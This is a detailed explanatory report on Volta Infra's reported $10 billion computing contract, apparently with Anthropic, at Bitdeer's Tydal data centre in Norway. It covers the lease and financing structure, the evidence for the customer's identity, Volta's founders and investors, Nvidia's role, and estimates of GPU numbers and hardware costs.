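# Volta Infra and Anthropic's $10 billion computing deal in Norway: the companies, contracts and financing

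## The parties, the contracts and what has been confirmed

On 4 August 2026 Volta Infra Holdings, a cloud company then seven months old, announced a $10 billion agreement to supply computing capacity to an AI laboratory from a data centre in Tydal, in central Norway. Volta did not name the laboratory. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported the same day that it was Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models. Bitdeer, a Nasdaq-listed bitcoin miner based in Singapore, owns the building. Dell supplies the computers, which run on Nvidia chips. Volta had raised only $300 million of its own by then, so most of the money for the computers has to come from outside investors and lenders.

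Companies like Volta are called neoclouds. They mainly rent out computing capacity for AI, whereas general cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell storage, databases and software to all kinds of businesses. The capacity consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, along with the networks and cooling they need. Volta's founders argue that only firms with the strongest balance sheets can pay up front for the newest chips, and they want to spread that cost for everyone else, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*. The firms they have in mind are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which fund data centres from their own resources. AI laboratories without such resources often depend on public-cloud capacity that is in short supply, according to StorageReview's *Volta Comes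 Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*.

The argument applies better to a small laboratory than to Anthropic, which raised $65 billion earlier in 2026, more than six times the price of the Norwegian contract. Anthropic seems to lack finished capacity more than cash, and it has been buying capacity from almost any company that has some. The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra* (2026) lists earlier agreements with SpaceX, the chip designer AMD and the network company Akamai, as well as reported talks with Meta. Renting also spares Anthropic from owning ageing chips when the contract ends.

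### Who pays whom

Under the customer contract, Anthropic reportedly pays Volta $10 billion over six years. Volta announced the sum and described a "strategic partnership", but disclosed neither the terms of the contract nor the number of GPUs. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* attributes the six-year term to Bloomberg. Accounts differ on how much of the $10 billion is for the Norwegian site at Tydal. *Investing in Volta*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which co-led Volta's latest funding round, ties the whole sum to the site. TheEnergyMag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*, summarising Bloomberg, reports that only part of the service comes from there. An investor ought to know, but an essay celebrating an investment may be imprecise. The difference matters because any capacity elsewhere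 would lower the price per megawatt at Tydal.

Volta pays rent out of this income. *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (w.media, 2026) identifies the parties to the site lease as two subsidiaries, Bitdeer's Tydal Data Center AS and Volta's Volta Tydal AS. Bitdeer (2026) values the lease at about $4.7 billion over 16 years. Spread evenly, that is roughly $290 million a year, less than a fifth of the $1.7 billion a year from the customer while that contract lasts. The rest has to cover the machines, their running costs and the return on the capital that bought them.

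Anthropic is not a party to the lease. *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), published by the Norwegian technology news site Digi.no, described a single 16-year agreement, worth 55 billion kroner, under which the Tydal company would supply computing power to Anthropic. This description combines two separate contracts, and the sum is hard to reconcile with other figures for the lease. The same article values the lease with its optional extension at nearly 76 billion kroner, and Bitdeer values it at $8 billion. At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the basic lease is worth about 45 billion kroner, the figure given in Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026).

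Volta advertised 133 megawatts at the Tydal site and Bitdeer leased out 121, and both figures are correct. The 121 megawatts are IT capacity, meaning the power available to the computers themselves. The 133 megawatts are gross capacity, which includes another 12 megawatts for cooling and for electricity lost on the way to the machines. The site therefore needs about 1.1 megawatts of supply for each megawatt of computing. Neither figure measures computing performance. WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) points out that performance depends on how many chips Volta installs and on the design of the networks, power and cooling around them.

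Volta chose Dell to supply the servers. According to StorageReview, Dell has said that the Norwegian site will use its PowerEdge XE9812 servers and its support services. The systems are from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which is new in 2026. The announcement did not include a purchase price, but the servers are probably the largest bill Volta faces before the customer's payments accumulate.

Volta has to pay that bill years before it receives the last of the $10 billion, and it covers the shortfall with outside capital. Financiers usually put the contracts, assets and debts of one site into a project company, a subsidiary with no other business. Lenders then rely on that site's income and equipment for repayment, and the debt can stay off the books of the larger company that benefits from it. The best-known case is Meta's data centre in Louisiana. According to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion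 bet* (2025), a joint venture owned 80% by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta issued the bonds, and Meta runs and leases the facility without carrying the full $27 billion of debt itself.

Anthropic already pays into a structure of this kind elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one in which investors committed $34.5 billion for TPUs, a type of AI chip. They lend in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the machines they could seize after a default. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall in the payments, up to a fixed maximum. Such a promise by a stronger party to cover another's obligations is called a backstop. Volta had no backstop from a hyperscaler or Nvidia at Tydal, according to Andreessen Horowitz. Volta Tydal AS signed the lease, so it appears to be the project company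 there, but it is unclear whether it also holds the customer contract and the machines.

A project company can raise both equity and debt. Project equity is money that investors put into a single project. They are repaid only after the lenders, and they bear losses first. Senior debt is repaid before all other claims, so it is safer for the lender and cheaper for the borrower. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the project equity comes from a $5 billion programme that Volta set up with the Spanish asset manager Azora, and international banks lead the senior debt. Developers persuade lenders by showing them a signed contract with a customer who can pay. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, described developers across the industry using their tenants' leases to convince investors that a data centre is creditworthy, and Volta has to use its $10 billion customer contract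 in the same way.

Bitdeer's tenant is a subsidiary of a start-up and owes rent for 16 years, so Bitdeer needed assurance that it would be paid. The usual instrument is a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a creditor if the bank's client does not. In August Bitdeer said it expected affiliates of JPMorgan and a second large financial institution to arrange letters of credit totalling about $1.3 billion, subject to customary conditions. Those letters would cover a little over a quarter of the basic rent, and Bitdeer would rely on Volta's credit for the rest.

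### The sequence of events

- **January 2026.** Former executives of the asset manager Brookfield founded Volta.
- **By 7 April.** Bitdeer, which bought the Tydal site in 2024 to mine bitcoin, had hired the Norwegian contractor Data Center Installations AS to convert it for AI. The plan, as w.media's *Bitdeer to develop 180 MW AI data center in Norway* (2026) reported it, was for 180 megawatts, more than Volta later leased.
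- **29 June.** Bitdeer (2026) disclosed that its subsidiary had signed a lease for the site with a tenant it did not name. The lease had not yet taken effect.
- **4 August.** Bitdeer named Volta as the tenant and published the main terms. Volta announced the $10 billion agreement, the Azora programme and its own fundraising, and Bloomberg named Anthropic. Bitdeer's shares rose 23% before the market opened, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).
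- **27 August.** JPMorgan had begun to approach lenders about a $5 billion debt package for Volta, The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026) reported from unnamed people. Neither company would comment.
- **13 October.** The loan was on the market that week. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, an exclusive for the news site Semafor, reported high interest rates and nervous lenders.
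- **20 November.** Conversion work at Tydal was still going on, under Haakon Bryhni, a professor who co-founded the data centre and had sold it to Bitdeer's owner, as Viseth (2026), in *Bygger «pustende datasenter» for en halv billion i Tydal*, reported.

In its June disclosure, Bitdeer warned that the lease depended on conditions outside its control, including whether Volta, the tenant, completed its own arrangements with a customer and suppliers. Volta did not want to owe 16 years of rent before it had a customer and machines. Bitdeer also said that it would publish the terms once the lease took effect, so its announcement of 4 August implies that Volta had met those conditions by then.

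On 4 August Bitdeer still only anticipated the letters of credit, and the first report that JPMorgan was sounding out lenders came three weeks later. The Next Web noted that nobody had explained whether the $5 billion loan was part of the $5 billion Azora programme or came on top of it. It also pointed out that the customer contract runs for six years while Volta cannot leave the lease before the tenth year, a mismatch that lenders would be bound to ask about.

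As of early December 2026, the deal has been signed but the site has not yet been handed over. Bitdeer is due to finish the first phase on 31 December and the second on 31 March 2027, according to Forkast. These dates agree with The Decoder's account of a handover in two phases through March. There seem to be no reports that the JPMorgan loan has closed. It may have closed anyway, since private lenders and borrowers often complete such loans without an announcement, but public reports show only that JPMorgan was looking for the money.

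### How good is the evidence that Anthropic is the customer?

In English, Volta and Bitdeer both called the customer only "a leading AI lab". In Norway, the Tydal subsidiary called it a leading American AI laboratory, and Digi.no added that the customer would be selling AI services to Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few companies that fit this description and could also commit $10 billion to a single supplier.

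Anthropic's name came from Bloomberg, which cited anonymous sources. Volta's chief executive, Anthropic and Bitdeer all declined to confirm it, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic's Next $10 Billion Wager Depends on Norwegian Hydropower*. Companies bound by a confidentiality clause would decline whether or not the report was right, so their refusals are very weak evidence either way. WowTale noted that The Times had also linked Volta's first Norwegian project to Anthropic, but this supports Bloomberg's report only if The Times had its own sources and wasn't following Bloomberg.

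Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, wrote the next day that Anthropic was "probably" the customer, and "probably" is still about the right word. Other journalists quickly left it out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, stated the deal as fact on the day of the announcement, and The Next Web did so again in its August report on the loan, but repeating the claim adds no evidence for it.

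The October coverage may add some independent evidence that Anthropic is the customer. DiMauro and Hoffman's article described the loan as debt for an "Anthropic-backed project in Norway". A bank that asks lenders for $5 billion has to give them some idea of whose payments will repay it, so journalists who talk to lenders could have learned the customer's name without relying on Bloomberg. A wrong name would be unlikely to survive two months of such conversations. The word "backed" could mislead, however, because Anthropic is not among the investors named in reports of Volta's funding, and its reported role is to buy computing capacity.

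## Volta: its founders, investors and role

Whichever laboratory signed the customer contract committed to a supplier with almost no history. Company filings reported in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026) show that Ricard Boada Rafart, who is 33, set up Volta in January with £1 of share capital. Its first accounts may not appear until the end of September 2027, so nobody outside the deal could look up its revenue or debts in August. The customer, the landlord and the investors relied largely on the founders' previous work and on a building that somebody else was already converting.

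### The founders and their first site

Boada, now chief executive, was a senior vice-president in Brookfield's infrastructure group, where he worked on AI deals, including a $5 billion partnership with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. His co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield and is Volta's chief corporate development officer. According to a16z, the two built Brookfield's AI infrastructure platform. Boada knew how to finance and develop data centres, and Gumuzio had the relationships needed to secure land and power.

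This praise comes from an investor and is probably generous. Boada was one senior vice-president in a very large firm, and the banks and landowners he dealt with could count on Brookfield's money. But his experience is relevant because, as The Next Web pointed out in its report on the fundraising, an AI cloud now depends as much on power contracts and bank relationships as on servers. a16z had largely avoided neoclouds until then, and its managing partner Raghu Raghuram said the founders' record in financing projects and securing power had changed the firm's mind.

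Raghuram and his colleague Shangda Xu now sit on Volta's board. They also wrote a16z's essay on the investment, which is one of the fullest public accounts of how Volta is supposed to work, so outsiders get much of their information about the company from two of its directors.

Volta could move quickly because Bitdeer was already preparing a suitable building at Tydal, not because of the founders' record. Volta didn't have to buy land, obtain a grid connection and build a large data centre, which hardly anyone could do within a year. Bitdeer was converting its site to Nvidia's reference design, mainly for colocation, in which tenants install their own computers in a landlord's halls. It needed a tenant, and the lease was conditional, so Volta could line up a customer and suppliers before it owed any rent.

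The site still needed someone to buy the computers. Bitdeer could in principle have done that too, because its group includes a cloud provider. In January Bitdeer AI (2026) announced that it had installed Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, the generation before Vera Rubin, in Malaysia. At Tydal, however, the group settled for rent and left Volta to find several billion dollars for the machines. Volta's willingness to take on that cost probably best explains how such a young company became the intermediary between a landlord and a customer who could have dealt with each other directly.

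### Genesis Cloud, the staff and the pipeline

Volta had no cloud software of its own when it started, so earlier in 2026 it acquired the technology of Genesis Cloud, a Munich company that had rented out GPUs since 2018. a16z wrote that Volta also acquired the team.

According to StorageReview, the software runs a public cloud, where customers rent GPUs as a service, and manages bare-metal clusters, where a customer gets whole physical servers rather than virtual machines. It is built around Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many computers. The bare-metal part probably matters more at Tydal. A laboratory of Anthropic's size has its own tools for spreading work over thousands of GPUs, and mainly needs its supplier to keep the machines and network working and replace failed parts quickly. The public cloud would suit the smaller customers that Volta hopes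 to win later.

a16z credits Genesis Cloud with more than 20,000 users and a proven platform. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*, an undated post on a trade blog, gives a less flattering picture of a company with 24 employees and $6.6 million in funding that was reportedly in liquidation. The evidence for the liquidation is thin. It consists of a Reddit post and the letters "i.L." after the company's name on its homepage, which in Germany mark a firm that is being wound up. If the post is right, Volta bought what remained of a failed business. This would fit the wording of its own announcement, which spoke of acquiring "technology".

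The two accounts are compatible, because Genesis Cloud had many users but few machines. In 2021 it was renting out gaming cards such as the RTX 3080 and 3090, and it added Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, only in November 2023. It had also operated from a second location, in Norway, since April 2022. DBTA's *VAST Data and Genesis Cloud Join Forces to Enhance AI* quotes its then chief executive, Stefan Schiefer, on choosing an outside company, VAST Data, to handle customers' data. Unlike most start-ups, the team has therefore spent years running GPUs for paying customers, but nothing in its record is close to a 121-megawatt installation of liquid-cooled racks for one demanding client.

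Volta has about 100 employees in London, Palo Alto and New York. If Bizety's figure is right, at most about a quarter of them came from Genesis Cloud. Volta is still hiring for basic functions. In November a16z's *Careers at Volta* listed 43 open jobs, among them directors of electrical and mechanical engineering, a procurement director, platform engineers and a safety engineer in Ås, the village at the centre of Tydal municipality. Volta was also looking for a senior director of global commissioning and handover to oversee the testing of new sites before customers use them. Bitdeer was due to hand over the first halls at Tydal within weeks. The director may be meant for later sites, and contractors can do the testing in the meantime, but Volta had evidently not yet filled some of its senior posts for this kind of work.

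The company also claims a development pipeline of more than 1 gigawatt in Europe and North America, and aims for several gigawatts by 2030. Tydal's 133 megawatts make up about an eighth of the current pipeline. Reports differ on how firm the rest is. The Decoder wrote that Volta said it had secured a gigawatt, while Verdict described the capacity as "planned". The Next Web named Texas and Wyoming as the next locations, and one of the November vacancies was for a delivery director in Helsinki, so Volta may have plans in Finland too. When Young asked about the status of the projects, Volta declined to answer.

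In this industry, "pipeline" can mean anything from a powered building to an application for a grid connection, and applications cost little. In Britain, requests for connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in under a year, with data centres accounting for at least 80 gigawatts. The regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a fee that developers would forfeit if they left the queue early. Until Volta names sites and grid agreements, the gigawatt is better read as work in progress.

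### The investors

Volta raised about $300 million in its first two funding rounds, a seed round and a Series A, and the investors valued it at $2.4 billion. Accounts differ on who led the Series A. PYMNTS's *Volta Exits Stealth at $2.4 Billion Valuation to Build AI Infrastructure*, which follows the company's press release, names Azora, a16z, Nvidia and the technology investment firm Altimeter as co-leaders. *Latham Advises a16z on Volta's US$300 Million Series A* (2026), from a16z's law firm, Latham & Watkins, lists only a16z and Altimeter as leads and Nvidia as a participant. The Latham & Watkins version is probably closer to what happened, because a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms for the others and the firm worked on those terms. Volta also has an obvious reason to list Nvidia prominently.

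The law firm also attributes the whole $300 million to the Series A, whereas Verdict gives it as the total for the seed and Series A rounds. If the $2.4 billion valuation includes the new money, $300 million buys an eighth of the company at that price. Seed investors usually pay less per share, so the outside investors together may own somewhat more than an eighth. Volta has not published a list of shareholders, but the founders and staff presumably hold most of the rest.

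Young compared the valuation with that of Balfour Beatty, a 117-year-old British construction group with 26,000 staff and £10.8 billion in yearly revenue. Volta, with 100 staff and no published revenue, is valued at two fifths as much as Balfour Beatty. Its investors are paying for the Norwegian contract and the chance of winning similar ones. One investor, Azora, will also finance individual sites through the Azora programme.

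Michael Dell's family office, the private firm that manages his fortune, invested in Volta. Several reports and Latham & Watkins call the investor "Dell", but Dell Technologies, the listed company he founded, is a separate business that sells Volta the servers for Tydal. Dell Technologies has no reported stake in Volta. If Volta failed, Dell Technologies would lose a customer and perhaps be left with unpaid bills. Michael Dell gains as an investor if Volta grows, and as a large shareholder in Dell Technologies when Volta buys the company's servers.

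### What it means to be an Nvidia Cloud Partner

Volta (2026) called itself an "NVIDIA Cloud Partner" in its launch announcement. In its public description of the partner programme, Nvidia does not promise to guarantee Volta's business or set chips aside for it, though a lender might hope for either.

Nvidia defines a Cloud Partner as a company whose main business is selling hosted software and services that run on Nvidia products. Its wider partner network has up to three levels, rising from Registered to Preferred to Elite. Registered partners invest in sales and technical training and get access to Nvidia's product and marketing tools. Preferred partners work towards training and revenue goals in return for further benefits. Nvidia also invites some Cloud Partners to become Reference Platform partners, which offer services built on its full range of hardware and software. It is unclear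 which of these Volta has reached.

Nvidia's Cloud Partners can build to its reference architecture, a tested plan for the servers, networks and management software of an AI data centre. Nvidia also provides training, support and help from its infrastructure specialists. This is very useful to a small company, because a badly designed network can leave expensive GPUs idle. The programme may also bring in some customers, since start-ups in two Nvidia support schemes can ask Cloud Partners for free computing credits.

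Partners that want to rent capacity to Nvidia itself face stricter rules. Nvidia (2026) requires them to come within 5% of its performance target on every block of a cluster (for example, 512 GPUs). They must respond to critical failures within 15 minutes at any hour, and their storage must be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. A provider that can meet these service levels may "be considered" as a supplier, but Nvidia does not promise to buy anything. Volta is selling to an AI laboratory, so these rules do not bind it at Tydal unless the customer has copied them into its contract.

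Nvidia gives some cloud companies guarantees by separate contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes an agreement that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity the neocloud CoreWeave cannot sell to its customers through 2032. a16z has ruled out an Nvidia backstop for the Norwegian project. Nvidia might still favour Volta when chips are scarce, but that advantage would come from its stake in the company or a private agreement, not from the partner title, which is fairly common and which Bitdeer AI also has.

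Nvidia plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to verify where their GPUs are, to combat smuggling, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 30 November. Nvidia has given no starting date. The rule would probably apply to Volta, which is based in London and has its first site in Norway. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute in Washington, estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to identify the building a GPU is in, but precise enough to detect a move to another continent.

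### Is Volta a broker?

In its press release, Volta calls itself "fully vertically integrated" and says it develops, finances, builds and operates AI data centres. A sceptic could argue that at Tydal it has mostly introduced other companies to one another. The division of work partly supports both views.

| Task at Tydal | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Owning the site | Bitdeer |
| Converting the building | A contractor hired by Bitdeer |
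| Designing the chips | Nvidia |
| Supplying the servers and helping to install them | Dell Technologies |
| Providing most of the capital | Outside investors and lenders, recruited by Volta |
| Winning the customer and signing the customer contract | Volta |
| Cloud software | Volta, using technology bought from Genesis Cloud |
| Running the computers for the customer | Volta, once the site opens |

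An oil company is vertically integrated when it owns the wells, the refineries and the petrol stations. By that standard Volta is not integrated at Tydal, where other companies own or supply most of the parts. Its claim to be integrated is easier to defend as a plan for later sites, which it intends to develop with Nvidia's DSX platform, a set of designs and tools for AI data centres. Volta is also trying to hire engineers who would be of little use to a firm that only arranged deals.

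Volta's role is closer to a general contractor's than a broker's. A general contractor agrees to deliver a finished house at a fixed price and hires the bricklayers, while a broker takes a commission for bringing a buyer and a seller together and has no further part in the deal. Volta has promised computing capacity to the customer, and its subsidiary has promised to pay Bitdeer rent for years after the customer contract ends. If Dell delivers late or the customer stops paying, Volta still has obligations to the other parties. The customer deals only with Volta, which earns a margin for taking the risk that the parts of the project don't work together.

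This also means that Volta's own skill is mostly untested. It has negotiated several large contracts at once, which is difficult, but it has yet to run a large cluster for a customer. Anthropic will judge it by how well it does this from 2027 onwards.

### A cloud for start-ups, with Anthropic as its first customer

a16z invested in Volta as a remedy for a problem of its other companies. Raghuram and Xu start from the lenders' usual demand for a creditworthy customer, who has to commit for about five years. A start-up typically raises enough money for 18 months, so it can't credibly promise five years of payments, however good its product. It has to rent at short notice, pay more and wait longer, and this year big technology companies have outbid start-ups for much of the short-term supply.

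In a16z's view, most large neoclouds have not helped, because they followed the cheapest capital and sold their capacity to hyperscalers. Volta is supposed to arrange the credit support, equity and debt for each project itself, so that the customer does not have to provide a guarantor. Raghuram and Xu call Volta the neocloud for "Little Tech", a16z's term for start-ups that compete with the technology giants.

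WowTale saw Volta's distinction in its financing, since it plans to use long customer contracts to attract cheaper capital from institutions. But according to a16z, the industry already works this way, so anything new about Volta would have to be the kind of customer it serves. Its first customer is reportedly one of the largest buyers of computing capacity in the world, and Anthropic can already get long contracts from other suppliers. Amazon has put up to $25 billion into Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, as Stanciuc reported. Anthropic has also signed a large agreement with Google and Broadcom, and AMD is investing $5 billion in it while supplying two gigawatts of GPUs. The Next Web also reports a $45 billion deal with the London neocloud Nscale and a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms.

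a16z can answer that it never promised to serve only small companies. Its essay lists leading AI laboratories among Volta's intended customers, along with newer laboratories and fast-growing makers of AI applications. Starting with a big client is also sensible. Lenders who have watched Volta deliver one project will be readier to finance the next, and they might then accept a weaker customer. Even the first project is a step in that direction if, as a16z wrote, no hyperscaler or Nvidia guaranteed it. Lenders to AI laboratories have often wanted such a guarantee, and Broadcom gave one for some of Anthropic's other chips.

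But lenders have good reason to worry about start-ups, and clever financing does not remove the risk. If Volta bought machines for a start-up on a six-year contract and the start-up ran out of money in the second year, Volta would have to find another tenant for the GPUs at the market rate. Genesis Cloud's own prices show how quickly that rate can fall. It charged $1.30 an hour for an RTX 3090 in April 2022 and $0.70 a year later, while the RTX 3080 went from $0.90 to $0.30. A lender who had relied on the old rates would have been badly exposed, although these were gaming cards and are a poor guide to the future price of Vera Rubin systems.

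Volta could manage this risk by charging start-ups more, putting more equity into each project or paying a stronger company to guarantee the rent, but each would reduce the saving a16z expects. It could also spread one site among many small customers, who are unlikely to all fail at once unless demand for AI falls generally. a16z has not said which option Volta will choose. a16z has a second interest in the outcome because it owns stakes in many start-ups that would like cheaper computing. Volta has not yet announced a long start-up contract of the kind a16z describes. One signed on affordable terms would be much better evidence for the idea than the Norwegian deal.

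### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia invests in Volta, which will spend billions of dollars on computers built around Nvidia chips. Critics call such arrangements circular. If Nvidia gives a cloud company $1 billion and the company spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $1 billion in sales paid for with its own money. Investors may then think demand is stronger than it is. In a slump, Nvidia would sell fewer chips at the same time as its stakes in the buyers lost value.

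According to The Next Web, Nvidia has made more than $40 billion of equity investments in AI this year and has discussed backing hundreds of billions of dollars of chip purchases for OpenAI. In January, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its shares. Nvidia also took part in a $2 billion round at Nscale.

The objection has little force at Volta because the sums are too small. Volta has not disclosed what it will pay for the computers at Tydal. The $5 billion JPMorgan loan gives a rough idea, though it may also cover other sites, or only part of the bill for this one. Six years of rent at Tydal come to about $1.8 billion, which leaves some $8.2 billion of the $10 billion customer contract for machines, running costs, interest and profit. If all of the capacity is at Tydal and Volta means to recover the cost of the machines within the contract, the machines have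 to cost less than $8.2 billion.

The entire $300 million equity round equals 6% of the $5 billion hardware bill. Nvidia's share of the round is not public, but at least five other investors took part. If Nvidia supplied a quarter, it put in $75 million, or 1.5% of the hardware bill. Some of that money will go on salaries and software. A contribution of this size cannot be creating Nvidia's sales at Tydal, because nearly all the money for the chips has to come from people who expect the customer to pay.

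Nvidia's investment is small, but it could have a large effect if it persuades others to lend. Gavin McLaughlin, an Nvidia executive, called the Volta deal "an important milestone for Europe", and some lenders may take Nvidia's involvement as a sign that the chips will arrive and that a powerful company wants the project to succeed. They would have no legal claim on Nvidia if the project failed. CoreWeave's lenders are better protected because Nvidia has promised to buy that company's unsold capacity, in addition to buying its shares.

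In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as much as the whole Norwegian contract is worth. If Anthropic is the customer, some of that money could pass from Anthropic to Volta, then through Dell back to Nvidia. Nvidia's share of any given payment is probably modest, because Anthropic has raised far more from others and has paying customers of its own. Still, Anthropic's sources of cash are a better place to look for circular financing at Tydal than Volta's list of shareholders.

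## What Anthropic is buying and at what price

If Bloomberg is right about the customer, Anthropic will have sole use of the computers at Tydal for six years. Bitdeer (2026) said all 121 megawatts of IT capacity would power Nvidia GPUs for one AI laboratory. Bitdeer plans to hand over four data halls in two equal phases, so each phase should give the customer about 60 megawatts of computing once Volta has installed and tested the machines.

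Little else about the product is public. StorageReview noted that Volta's launch announcement omitted the number of GPUs, the network design, the deployment schedule and the contract terms. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether Anthropic pays less when machines are out of order. They can estimate the number of GPUs from the power supply, and then the hourly price from the number of GPUs, but any error in the first estimate carries over into the second.

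### The machines

Volta plans to fill the halls with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. Each rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The CPUs are general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs and run ordinary software.

Unlike a cabinet of separate servers, an NVL72 connects all 72 of its GPUs through a switching system called NVLink. Each GPU can exchange data with the others in its rack at 3 terabytes a second, nearly seven times as fast as with GPUs in other racks. The speed is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many component networks for each piece of text. Those networks sit on different GPUs, which constantly pass results to one another and would wait much longer if the data had to leave the rack.

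Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or 20.7 terabytes for the whole rack. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Nvidia uses in its training comparison, would take up roughly 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. One rack could hold it with three quarters of the fast memory left for the text users are working on.

Nvidia has lowered some of its specifications this year. A preliminary datasheet from June listed up to 22 terabytes a second between each GPU and its memory, and up to 3.6 terabytes a second over NVLink. The product page now lists 19.2 and 3 terabytes a second. Peak computing speed is unchanged, but the cut could still slow Anthropic down, because a GPU generating text often spends longer fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. Anthropic would bear that loss if it is buying a set number of racks or megawatts, but Volta would bear it if the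 contract guarantees performance.

A rack can draw up to 227 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred electric kettles. Nvidia calls this maximum the thermal design power and uses it to plan wiring and cooling, not to forecast everyday use. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which is too much for fans to remove from one rack. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a heat exchanger, where a separate water loop takes it out of the hall.

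The liquid can enter the rack at 45°C and still cool the chips, which run hotter. Outside air easily cools water that warm, so in a cool climate large outdoor radiators can do most of the cooling without chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and one in Arizona to need it for much of the year.

Cooling and losses at Tydal add only about a tenth to the power for the computers, partly because Tydal is colder than Ireland. A Siemens (2026) design for the same kind of rack has 136 megawatts of facility capacity for 100 megawatts of computing. Part of the difference may be reserve capacity that the Siemens site would rarely use.

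Dell sells the NVL72 as the PowerEdge XE9812, which Nvidia says is built on its own rack. Nvidia has therefore determined most of the design, while Dell supplies the systems and helps Volta deploy them. Dell also offers PowerRack, which combines computing, networking and storage in one system. Dell has not said whether Volta also ordered PowerRack, so the supplier of the network between the racks is unknown.

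### From megawatts to GPUs

The simplest estimate divides 121 megawatts by 227 kilowatts per rack, which gives 533 racks, or about 38,400 GPUs. It assumes that Volta reserves the maximum power for every rack, which makes the estimate too low, and that nothing else uses any of the 121 megawatts, which makes it too high.

Storage, control servers and the switches between racks also need power. In an example campus in Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, the shared network and storage core and its cooling account for about 9% of the load. If Volta set aside the same share at Tydal, it would have room for 487 racks, or 35,000 GPUs. Supermicro, one of Dell's competitors, allows even more in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which budgets 5 megawatts for a block of 16 racks that would themselves draw at most 3.6. On that budget, Tydal would hold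 about 27,900 GPUs.

However, racks rarely all draw their maximum power at once, because GPUs work in bursts and then wait for data or save their progress. An operator who reserves the full 227 kilowatts for every rack therefore leaves some power unused. Nvidia's MaxLPS system includes software that moves this spare power to racks that can use it. In Nvidia's illustration, a group of racks with a budget of 540 kilowatts leaves 170 kilowatts unused, and the software frees enough of that for one more rack.

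Nvidia projects that a site planned around this method can hold up to 40% more GPUs. Its design fits 40,000 into 100 megawatts, and at that density Tydal would hold about 48,400. Siemens has a more moderate design, with 32 blocks in about 103 megawatts. If those blocks also contain 16 racks each, the same density would give 43,300 GPUs at Tydal.

Nvidia's overview of its campus design also lists 330 kilowatts for an NVL72 cabinet, which would reduce the estimate to 26,400 GPUs. That can't be the average draw, because the example campus in the same document has an IT load of about 250 megawatts, and its 1,536 racks alone would need 507 megawatts at 330 kilowatts each. The figure is more likely a peak rating for the wiring and cooling around a single cabinet.

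The number of GPUs at Tydal depends partly on what Anthropic runs there. Sharing power saves more in inference (answering users' requests) than in training, when racks run closer to their limits. Digi.no reported that the customer would sell AI services to Europe, which suggests inference and therefore more GPUs. But Nvidia's power-sharing software is still only a developer preview, and a new company with lenders to satisfy may not want to depend on it from the first day.

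A reasonable middle estimate for Tydal is about 38,000 GPUs, with a plausible range of 28,000 to 48,000. Even 28,000 would make it a large installation. Nscale is adding more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft at Narvik, in northern Norway, according to Converge Digest, and Japan's new national AI system will have 27,500.

### The hardware bill

Nvidia and Dell have not published a price for the rack, but several analysts have estimated it. Morgan Stanley estimates a price of about $7.8 million for the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware. That is almost twice the $4 million for a GB300 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack. The bank puts the 72 GPUs at $55,000 each, or about $4 million together. The other half covers the rest of the system, including the CPUs, switches, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling.

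Other estimates are higher, partly because memory has become expensive. Another report by Tom's Hardware puts the price at up to $8.8 million, including about $1 million for storage. The investment bank Bernstein expects $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein thinks the fast memory in the GPUs could cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, or $1.1 million per rack.

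At these prices, 533 racks would cost between $4.2 billion and $4.9 billion. Volta may well pay near the top of that range, since Morgan Stanley's figure is for companies that buy far more. There is no sign that Nvidia gives Volta a discount for being a shareholder's company.

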